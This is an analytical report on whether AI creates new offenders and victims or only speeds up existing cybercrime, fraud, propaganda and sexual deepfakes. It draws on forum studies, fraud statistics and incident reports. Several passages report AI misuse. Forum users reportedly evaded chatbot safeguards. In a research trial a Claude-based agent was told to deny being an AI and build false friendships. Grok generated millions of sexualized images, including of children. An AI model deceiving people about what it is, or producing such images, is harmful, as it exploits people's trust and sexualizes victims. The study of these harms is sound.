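Programmers have long searched for error messages, copied code from websites and kept cheat sheets of commands they forget. Hughes and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2025, AI mostly took over these chores for people who could already program. Many of the users' success stories came from day jobs and hobbies rather than crime. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malicious software.

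Beginners gained little from chatbots. Experienced users explained that you have to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong, and a beginner whose program fails can't tell which part broke. Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts on forums, which were for sale, or free once they had lost some of their value. These scripts had removed much of the need for skill before chatbots arrived, so chatbots added few offenders.

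Much of cybercrime works like a small service business, in which people rent tools from each other and spend their time finding customers, avoiding detection and turning stolen access into cash, so writing code was not the main obstacle. Hughes and colleagues saw AI make more difference in businesses that already depended on automation, such as running fake social media accounts, filling websites with text to earn advertising money, and some romance fraud.

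Chatbots sold specifically to criminals, the best known of which was WormGPT, attracted a lot of attention. Forum users often asked for free access and speculated about how these products might change hacking, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one of them took it off the market and admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Interest declined from early 2024.

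Hughes and colleagues also doubt that chatbots can replace forums as a way into cybercrime, because new members want company and belonging as much as instruction. This seems to conflict with Weulen Kranenbarg's evidence that people can learn to hack without criminal friends, but both may be right. People who join a forum are likely to be the ones who want company, and those who prefer to learn alone would be missing from the Cambridge data.

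### Wider use in 2026

The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. If they sampled the same forums in the same way, new threads matching their AI terms rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000.

From January 2026, coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, became widely used on the forums, as they did in ordinary software companies. People still used them mainly for routine programming that supported illegal businesses. Newcomers to the forums complained that they couldn't get anything useful from the assistants, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who already had skills used them effectively. Other forum users complained that AI-written programs had become hard to maintain.

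The assistants also didn't make their users noticeably richer. Many members reported that prices for software work were falling. A typical poster announced that he had finished a project with AI and then complained that he couldn't make money from it. This suggests that AI had increased the supply of programs faster than the demand for them. But if criminal software becomes cheaper, more people can afford it, so a programmer can add to the total harm without earning more.

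The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier years. The language model picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and they had found that threads chosen this way exaggerate the importance of AI coding. A sharp rise in threads that mention Claude supports their finding that use became widespread, but it is weaker evidence of who benefited.

AI may also push skilled people into crime by taking their legitimate work. From mid-2025, forum users worried increasingly about losing programming jobs, and one web developer complained that he could no longer find clients because so many amateurs were offering AI-written websites. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this could eventually be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. If a programmer lost his work to AI and turned to hacking, AI would have caused additional harm even if he never used it to hack. This is still a prediction,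 and the forum posts show anxiety about work more clearly than they show anyone turning to crime.

### What held adoption back

The Cambridge team studied forums that anyone can join, so they could have missed more capable offenders. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) looked at 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after careful vetting. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums. Its search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, from which they kept 163 conversations among 1,661 contributors. They left out threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency investment schemes and long lists of free AI tools.

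They rated 40 percent of the conversations as showing little technical knowledge, 28 percent a moderate amount and 32 percent expert knowledge. Interest in AI therefore extended well beyond beginners, although these figures don't give the share of people at each level, because experts and beginners often posted in the same thread. In March 2025 the administrators of Exploit.in, one of the more exclusive forums, agreed to open a section for AI after members said they were falling behind.

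Dupont and colleagues conclude that offenders were still at the stage of curiosity and experiment in the first half of 2025. Several things held them back:

- **Poor results.** The most common complaint was that AI-written code was full of mistakes and that models could not handle complex tasks.
- **Distrust of sellers.** Members discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of these came up only once or twice, and many products were of little value or outright scams. One user worried that the seller of an automated calling system could secretly collect whatever its users stole.
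- **Fear of being watched.** Experienced users assumed that AI companies read their conversations and cooperate with the police.
- **Safeguards.** Mainstream models refused many requests, and members thought the models they could run privately were weaker.

Most of these problems are worse for a beginner than for an expert, who can correct faulty code, recognise a worthless product and set up a model on his own computer. They could therefore have kept out newcomers while only slowing down people who already had skills. One experienced French-speaking user said AI saved him a huge amount of time. He also worried about what a beginner might do with it, but that was speculation rather than something he had experienced.

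Slow adoption in early 2025 is weak evidence about later years. Dupont and colleagues base their analysis on a theory of how innovations spread, in which a few enthusiasts try something first and most people follow only after they have seen it work. Under that theory, even a tool that everyone eventually uses can have few users at first.

### Who would be missing from a forum

People who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet about it. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members often hold back their most valuable knowledge, and that some posters are undercover security analysts. Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may stay silent, but argue that when a technique works, somebody usually starts selling tools, tutorials or technical support for it. They found almost no such trade in AI for the technical side of cybercrime, even though anyone with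 a reliable method could have gained money and status by offering it.

This argument is persuasive for tools worth selling, but much weaker for beginners who ask an ordinary chatbot for help, because they don't need to buy anything or join a forum. If AI can do what a forum does, the newcomers it creates are the offenders least likely to appear in forum data. Forum users complained that traffic was falling and blamed Google's AI summaries. The two studies are therefore better evidence that AI had not transformed the work of existing offenders than that it had brought in few new ones.

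### Did attacks rise when ChatGPT came out?

Another approach is to count all attacks without identifying who used AI. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, using two public databases. AbuseIPDB, which collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity, supplied about 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, supplied 281,115 from January 2021 to October 2023.

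Their method fits one line to the weeks before the release and another to the weeks after it:

Weekly reports = starting level + trend × weeks since the start + jump at release + change in trend × weeks since release

The table gives their estimates. The first row is their fitted trend extended to the week of the release, and the percentages give the jump relative to that level.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
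|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports just before the release | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Change in the weekly trend afterwards | −16,670 | +10 |

Luu and Samuel also used a model that allows for each week's reports to resemble the previous week's. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the size of the jump in scams became much less certain, with a range from 58 to 1,342 reports a week. Neither change in trend was distinguishable from zero.

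Unlike a count of "AI-enabled" crimes, the study compares the total with an estimated baseline. But Luu and Samuel's estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and they have no comparison group, such as a type of attack that AI could not have helped with. Anything else that changed at about the same time could have produced the same jump. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which left many customers anxious to recover their money and therefore easy targets for scammers. Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin, but that wouldn't remove such an effect.

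The rise in scams also came suspiciously quickly. For ChatGPT to cause an immediate 76 percent rise, criminals would have had to start using it within days. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of reselling AI access and getting around safeguards picked up only after a few months. A steep rise over those months could also appear as a jump in Luu and Samuel's model, but then anything else that happened in the same months could equally explain the rise.

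Reports can increase without any increase in crime if more administrators sign up to a database or connect software that files reports automatically. Luu and Samuel also note that the reported activity may include harmless web scraping, the bulk collection of text or data from websites. AI companies scrape the web to train their models, so some of the increase in reported addresses could come from them rather than from criminals.

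Even if ChatGPT did cause the jumps, the figures couldn't show who was responsible, because one offender can attack from thousands of addresses and several new offenders can share a single address. Luu and Samuel call for caution about cause and effect. Their study suggests that something changed around the end of 2022, but it is consistent with AI having had a large effect or none.

### Individual offenders

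Police cases come closer to showing whether a particular person was a newcomer. In May 2024, according to Japanese press reports, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man who had used several chatbots to write a simple piece of ransomware. He had no IT training and reportedly said he had thought AI could do anything if he asked it. He seems to have been a newcomer to this kind of offence, since he probably could not have written the program alone. But police found no sign that he had harmed anyone with it, and without AI he could still have obtained someone else's ransomware, as many people without skills had done before him.

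The teenagers whom Japanese police arrested in 2025 were more skilled. In February, police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 for using stolen passwords to open mobile phone accounts with Rakuten and sell them. The boys had reportedly written their own program and used ChatGPT to improve it. In December, police arrested a 17-year-old in Osaka over an attack on a chain of internet cafés that exposed the data of about seven million customers. He had been teaching himself programming since primary school and had won a prize in a cybersecurity contest.

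Both cases fit the forum evidence, because AI apparently sped up work that the teenagers could largely do already. They also show why age is a poor guide to whether AI drew someone into cybercrime, since a 14-year-old's first offence will often be recent whether or not AI caused it. A handful of arrests can't show how common either type of offender is, because police and journalists are more likely to mention AI when it makes the story surprising.

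AI companies can see more of what their users do than the police can. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that he could not have built or repaired it without Claude. If so, AI gave him a new capability, and his customers needed even less skill than he did. This is stronger evidence that AI helps low-skilled people commit cybercrime than anything in the Cambridge study. But it is only one case, and Anthropic inferred from his conversations what he could have done alone.

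Anthropic's best-known case, by contrast, involved professional spies who would have been spying anyway. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI to run common, freely available tools on a larger scale, and that critics questioned how often this worked. Any added harm therefore came from intensifying the group's spying. Hughes and colleagues are wary of such reports in general, because security companies have a commercial interest in presenting small experiments as major threats.

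### The attacks of autumn 2026

The situation seems to have changed just after the forum studies ended. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software companies then began repairing flaws at record rates, partly because AI was finding so many. Martin reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

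Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software, made for authorised security testing, that lets an AI model carry out a series of steps by itself. Some attacks put services out of action and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

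The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools the AI used offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The AI was faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without it. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

An attack can add harm even if nothing about it is new. Suppose one in every 100 organisations has left some well-known weakness open. A criminal group that checks 500 organisations a month by hand will find five it can break into. With AI, it checks 5,000 and finds 50, still using old techniques. Many of the additional victims might never have been attacked otherwise, because a mistake can go unnoticed for years and does no damage until someone finds it. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key that AI can now find in minutes.

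The increase would not continue indefinitely. Other groups would be looking for the same 1 percent, so some of the 50 would have been attacked by a rival anyway. Frightened organisations would also fix their mistakes. In the long run, the number of added attacks would depend on how often people leave new weaknesses open rather than how fast criminals can search.

The NCSC's statement that the tools offer nothing new also applies only to the "typical" attacker. Software that chooses and runs the tools could give a new capability to someone who has never hacked anything. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC had already judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of people and states the means to break into computers. In its latest annual review, which appears in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the agency expects AI to change attackers' speed,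 scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

The rise may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, the NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks, some of which may have replaced attacks by older methods. Complete replacement is unlikely, because the agency describes attacks as becoming cheaper and more persistent, but Martin gives no figures for the total. Second, the software is "noisy", or easy to detect, so defenders will notice a larger share of these attacks than of those by a careful human.

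The noise is also weak evidence about who the attackers are. Skilled intruders usually try to stay hidden, so a wave of conspicuous attacks might mean that less skilled people are taking part. It might equally mean that skilled groups have found a method that takes little effort and don't mind if most attempts fail. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, which shows that experienced attackers had adopted it but not how many beginners had.

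### Do the forum findings still hold?

Hughes and colleagues found that cybercriminals rarely invent technology, and argued that they adapt mature, legitimate products instead. The finding has held up well. The attackers of autumn 2026 adapted software from security testers. The researchers also expected criminal markets to change once ordinary businesses had learned to use AI for whole tasks instead of single questions.

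Their finding that novices gain little looks less secure. It rested on beginners' inability to recognise and correct an AI system's mistakes. According to the NCSC, the new attack software learns instantly from its failures. If it can do this reliably, users no longer need to understand why an attempt failed, and one of the main advantages of experience disappears. Beginners would still need to choose profitable victims, launder money and avoid arrest. These business skills mattered more than coding even before AI, and nothing in the autumn reports suggests that the new software supplies them. The software may help beginners break in without helping them make a living from it. Someone who only wants to cause disruption would need those skills less.

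The researchers told policymakers "don't panic", arguing that adoption had been piecemeal and had transformed little. That was a fair reading of the forums up to July 2026, but it can't be extended to the rise that began in September. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of who carried out the autumn attacks. Even a forum study might not show this, because the software is widely available and a new user may never ask for help. Arrest records would be more informative if they included suspects' technical background and earlier offences, but cases usually take months or years to reach court.

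Models have meanwhile become more capable. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described earlier in 2026, an Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. On 1 December the NCSC announced what it called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, even though its designers had not planted a flaw for them to find.

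This result goes beyond the autumn attacks, which relied on well-known weaknesses. A model that can get in without a planted flaw may be able to break into organisations that have avoided the usual mistakes. But researchers directed the model in this test, and the attackers the NCSC observed were mostly using cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. How soon criminals gain the newer abilities depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up and how well companies can keep resellers away from their best systems.

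## Has AI added fraud and propaganda or made existing operations cheaper?

Scam compounds and state propaganda offices employed large staffs long before chatbots existed. Their managers can use the time AI saves to reach more people or to cut staff. Cutting staff lowers costs without adding victims or readers.

### The work inside a scam compound

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a scam in which someone spends weeks winning a stranger's trust or love and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mainly from compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

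Low-level workers in scam compounds message large numbers of strangers, drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious, and chat with the rest for weeks or months, following scripts. Once a target trusts them, a senior scammer takes over and extracts the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did only the messaging and trust-building. Gressel and colleagues consider these jobs easy to automate because they consist of repetitive written conversation. Other compounds may divide the work differently, and the figure doesn't measure how many workers AI has replaced.

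All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Fewer than 35 percent described experiments with automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

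### A blind trial of AI against people

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust by itself. They asked volunteers to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers did not know that one of the two was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent added typing delays and small mistakes to its messages and had instructions to deny being an AI. After seven days, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

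The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human (p < 0.01). About 46 percent (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent (roughly four) for the human. Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called it "almost addictive".

The trial shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week, but it is weaker evidence that AI beats a professional scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. A scammer with months of practice, under threat of violence if he misses his quota, would probably do better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. Because everyone had agreed to chat every day, the trial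 couldn't measure how many strangers would have ignored the AI's first message.

### Fewer workers or more victims

In a division of 300 people, 87 percent is 261 workers. If AI let each of them handle three times as many conversations, the compound could defraud as many people as before with 87 workers, 174 fewer. If it would otherwise have held trafficked people in those 174 jobs, AI would reduce forced labour, a harm not counted in fraud statistics.

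The bosses could instead keep all 261 and win the trust of three times as many targets. This would triple the number of victims only if the senior scammers could handle all the targets. Insiders said that gangs reserve the final stage for their most skilled people because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. If the senior scammers were already busy, they might choose the richest third of the targets, and the same number of victims would lose more money.

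The low cost of trafficked workers makes it more likely that AI has added harm so far. A boss who pays his workers almost nothing saves little by replacing them with AI, so he has more reason to use it to help them target more people. This would change if AI became cheaper than captive labour, or if police raids made large compounds too risky. Even if the number of victims didn't rise, AI could then add harm by letting a gang survive a raid that would otherwise have shut it down.

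At least one gang has automated the first stage of its scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed the men on to human scammers. The scammers' records suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not check this. The company thinks the targeted advertisements played a large part in attracting people, and a gang could buy such advertisements without AI.

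### Total fraud and AI-labelled fraud

American losses to online crime rose by 26 percent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Complaints rose by 17 percent, from 859,532 to just over a million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from additional complaints rather than a larger average loss per complaint.

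The FBI's annual report had no section on AI until the 2025 edition, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), so the growth of AI-labelled fraud is unknown. Even with several years of figures, reports of AI fraud may grow faster than the use of AI in fraud, because victims learn to suspect AI.

The label also seems to miss most uses of AI. Romance-baiting scams end in a fake investment, and every insider interviewed since late 2024 reported using ChatGPT. Yet by iTnews' figures, only about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion Americans lost to investment fraud in 2025 carried the AI label. Other kinds of offender commit much of this fraud, but the gap is so wide that many victims of AI-assisted scams probably never knew AI was involved.

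British figures let us compare recent fraud with fraud before ChatGPT. The table shows 2025 payment fraud losses from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, as reported in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. In authorised fraud, criminals trick the victim into making the payment, while in unauthorised fraud they make it themselves, for example with a stolen card.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
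|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £703.4 million | −5% |
| Authorised | £576.4 million | +19% |
| Investment scams (part of authorised) | £221.5 million | +40% |
| Total | £1.28 billion | +4% |

Losses rose in frauds where criminals have to persuade someone, which chatbots do well. UK Finance (2026) blames criminals who use AI to "industrialise operations". But the same pattern would appear if better bank security had pushed criminals from stealing card details to deceiving customers. Two-thirds of authorised fraud cases began online, which City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treats as a sign of AI, but most of those cases might have begun online without AI.

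The longer trend also shows no obvious effect of AI. City AM reports that authorised fraud cost £583.2 million in 2021, slightly more than in 2025 even before adjusting for inflation. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of authorised cases fell by 20 percent in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. UK Finance attributed the drop to better detection by banks and greater public awareness. AI may still have added fraud that these defences offset.

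Fraud can also grow just because people make more payments. Open Banking (2026) covers a British system that lets apps make payments directly from bank accounts. In it, firms reported that fraud was growing roughly in line with the number of payments, and that scams were becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one part of the payments market, but it doesn't suggest a sudden surge in fraud per payment.

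### Cloned voices and family emergencies

Long before voice cloning, fraudsters phoned older people and pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident or was in jail and needed money at once. They begged the grandparent not to tell anyone. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI says that scammers now use cloned voices and fake videos of loved ones. A cloned voice makes the same story more convincing.

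Voice cloning can make scam calls more convincing without increasing the number of victims, because each call takes more preparation. The fraudster needs a recording of a particular person and the phone number of a relative, while an ordinary call can work on any grandparent who picks up. Suppose that in a month he could either make 1,000 ordinary calls and fool 1 percent of the people he reached, for ten victims, or make 200 cloned-voice calls and fool 4 percent, for eight. If software also found the recordings and relatives for him, he could make 1,000 cloned-voice calls and have 40 victims.

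Investigators would need a count of all family-emergency scam calls, with or without cloned voices, to tell these cases apart. None of the ten costliest crime types the FBI's IC3 lists for 2025 covers these calls separately.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The best evidence on output comes from DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed propaganda network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the site's adoption of AI as a natural experiment, comparing nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. After adopting AI, the site covered a wider range of topics and, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, doubled its output. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier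 ones.

The operators therefore used AI to publish more, whether or not they also cut staff. With only one site, it is hard to rule out other causes, such as a budget increase around the same time. But the finding that quality held up matters because a site that doubled its output by publishing nonsense might have persuaded fewer people than before.

Publishing twice as many persuasive articles would persuade twice as many people only if each article still had as many readers. Researchers supplied the readers in the survey, but the site had to attract its own. An American who already saw one of its articles each week wouldn't necessarily read two if the site published twice as many.

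A second campaign shows how output can grow faster than its likely effect. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with the help of AI, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Many pushed the same story in different forms. Someone who sees three versions of a false story may be more likely to believe it, but the campaign has still reached only one person.

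### How many people the propaganda reached

OpenAI rates the influence operations it shuts down on a scale published by the Brookings Institution, from 1 for content that stays within one platform and community to 6 for the greatest impact. The table lists operations from OpenAI's 2026 reports. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of them, both from October.

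| Operation | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs | Little or no reaction to most posts | 1 |
| A supposed institute promoted from Russia | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most related Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Posts for Rybar, a Russian media network | From 57 to more than 150,000 views in one batch | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | A few reactions per Facebook post, some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
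| Pro-Russian articles in Africa by an apparently invented academic | Small Facebook audience, articles on mainstream news sites | Low 4 |
| Fake journalists run from Iran | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, few comments | 4 |
| A Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Fact checks and official denials | 5 |

Reach depended heavily on who published the content. A Rybar operator asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI increases the volume of content and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution.

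AI can also save operators little money when their content was already cheap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on the supposed institute's website were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the site.

The most successful operation relied on local staff at its Latin American research centre, who wrote most of what the centre published and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also spread a fake recording in which a Bolivian water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Forgers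 and actors could have produced such material without AI, though perhaps more slowly.

AI is more likely to have added harm in the Iranian operation. The operation used at least seven fake journalists, and fluent writing in a foreign language may have helped their articles get past editors who would have rejected clumsy writing. But a few competent writers could have produced 100 articles without AI, and Johnson notes that the stories often drew little response.

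These ratings measure how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. An article on a news site can be rated 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. The operations in the reports may be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns with almost no audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Operations that neither company detected could have reached more people or fewer.

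### Limits on money and attention

Even if AI makes messages almost free, there are only so many people to deceive. Suppose that a certain number of people would fall for a particular scam if it reached them, and that scammers reach them at random. If each of these people would get an average of *k* convincing approaches a year, then:

Share defrauded at least once = 1 − e^(−k)

If scammers approach people at random and everyone they approach falls for the scam, they defraud 9.5 percent of people at an average of 0.1 approaches per person. If AI doubles the average to 0.2, the share nearly doubles, to 18.1 percent. But if the average is already 2, doubling it raises the share only from 86.5 to 98.2 percent. Most of the additional scams would then hit people whom another scammer would have defrauded anyway, so the replacement ratio would be high.

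Fraud does not seem to be close to that limit. British losses to investment scams rose by 40 percent in a year, which would be very unlikely if scammers had already found nearly everyone they could deceive. Victims can also be defrauded again. OpenAI describes another network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers and offer to recover money people had lost to earlier scams.

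People may grow warier as scams become more common, but judging by the British figures, wariness seems to limit fraud only a little. Public awareness helped to cut authorised fraud cases in 2024, but losses rose by 19 percent a year later. A gang can also change its story or use AI translation to target people in a country where the scam is still unfamiliar.

People's limited attention probably restrains propaganda more than fraud. A scammer who sends 10,000 messages can profit from one wealthy victim, so he benefits from sending messages more cheaply even if almost everyone ignores them. Persuading one reader in 10,000 achieves very little for a propagandist, unless that reader is an editor or has a large following.

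## Do AI sexual images and AI cheating come from people who would have done it anyway?

AI has probably led to many fake sexual images that would not otherwise have been made, while much AI cheating seems to replace cheating students already did in other ways. Unlike scam compounds and propaganda offices, which misuse AI as a business, people who make a fake nude of a classmate or hand in a chatbot's essay mostly do it in their spare time, and many see little wrong with it.

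### Who makes fake nudes

People could make fake nudes with photo-editing software long before generative AI, but a convincing one took skill and time. An "undressing" app needs only a photograph of someone in clothes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and counts incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. In one of the earliest, teenage boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of dozens of girls at their school.

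Two surveys by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, give slightly different figures for how common fake nudes are among young people. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Two percent said they had made a fake nude of someone else, and 6 percent said someone had made one of them. In *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which surveyed 657 teenagers, the figures were 2 and 4 percent. The difference between 6 and 4 percent could easily be chance in samples of this size.

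*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports far higher figures than Thorn's from 557 American teenagers. About 55 percent had made an image with an undressing tool, and 36 percent said someone had made a fake nude of them without their consent. The first figure includes pictures teenagers made of themselves, but the second is at least six times Thorn's. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part, so these families may be unusual. Thorn's figures are closer to those from surveys of adults, though shame probably leads some people to deny what they have done.

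The best comparison with older methods comes from a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States by Umbach and colleagues. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 percent had used AI to make sexual images of someone without consent, or had shared or threatened to share such images. Only 1.4 percent had done the same with images altered without AI. Both figures cover the time since participants turned 18, so AI had overtaken the older methods within a few years.

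Even if everyone who reported doing this without AI also did it with AI, more than half of the AI group had never reported doing it without AI. They may be newcomers, but some might have learned photo editing if no app had existed. Others may only have passed on an image that someone else made. Researchers don't seem to have asked people who made the images what they would have done without AI.

### What the makers wanted

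Motives provide some indirect evidence. The makers in Umbach's survey most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Someone who makes a fake nude to see what an app can do has no reason to make one without the app. The 24 makers in Thorn's first survey gave reasons including curiosity, a dare and revenge on a bully. Most had downloaded their tools from an app store. A few named ordinary photo editors, so they might have made the images without AI.

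*AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) found that in Spain, the main motives for this abuse included seeking attention, trolling and not thinking about the consequences. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), based on interviews with 10 makers and 15 victims in Australia, also stresses how easy the images are to create. Male makers tended to blame this ease, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025). They may be right that they would not have made the images otherwise, but blaming the technology also gives them a convenient excuse.

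People who want to hurt a particular person have more reason to look for another method if they can't use AI. In Umbach's survey, 22 percent of makers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also found that control, power and public humiliation drove many requests for fake images. Such people can get someone else to make the images. OECD's *AI-Generated Sexual Deepfakes of Minors Lead to Arrests in Japan* describes a man who made and posted hundreds of images at the request of a high-school student. Someone willing to commission images from a stranger might also have paid for photographs edited by hand, but could probably have afforded far fewer.

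A vengeful former partner may also have real intimate pictures to share. Image-based sexual abuse was already common. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6 percent had experienced some form of it, including threats and secret filming as well as fakes. If a man posts a fake of his former girlfriend instead of a real picture, AI has replaced one abuse with another. But AI also lets him target any colleague, classmate or stranger whose photograph he finds online, even if he has no real intimate pictures of them.

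If fakes were replacing real pictures, fewer real ones should be circulating. Thorn found that the share of teenagers who had received a nude of another child from someone online fell from 11 percent in 2024 to 7 percent in 2025. Reports of bullying and most other unwelcome experiences online also fell, so a general decline explains the drop at least as well as replacement does.

### The Grok episode

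On 29 December 2025, the social media platform X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with its AI chatbot, Grok. People used it to make images of women and children undressed or in bikinis. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added more restrictions on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualized images in total. An estimated 23,000 of these showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times made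 a separate estimate, and both estimates put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

People editing photos by hand could not have made 3 million images in 11 days. At half an hour per image, that would have taken 17,000 people working eight hours every day. Nearly all of these images would therefore not have existed without AI. The number of additional victims is much smaller, because one user can make many versions of the same photograph.

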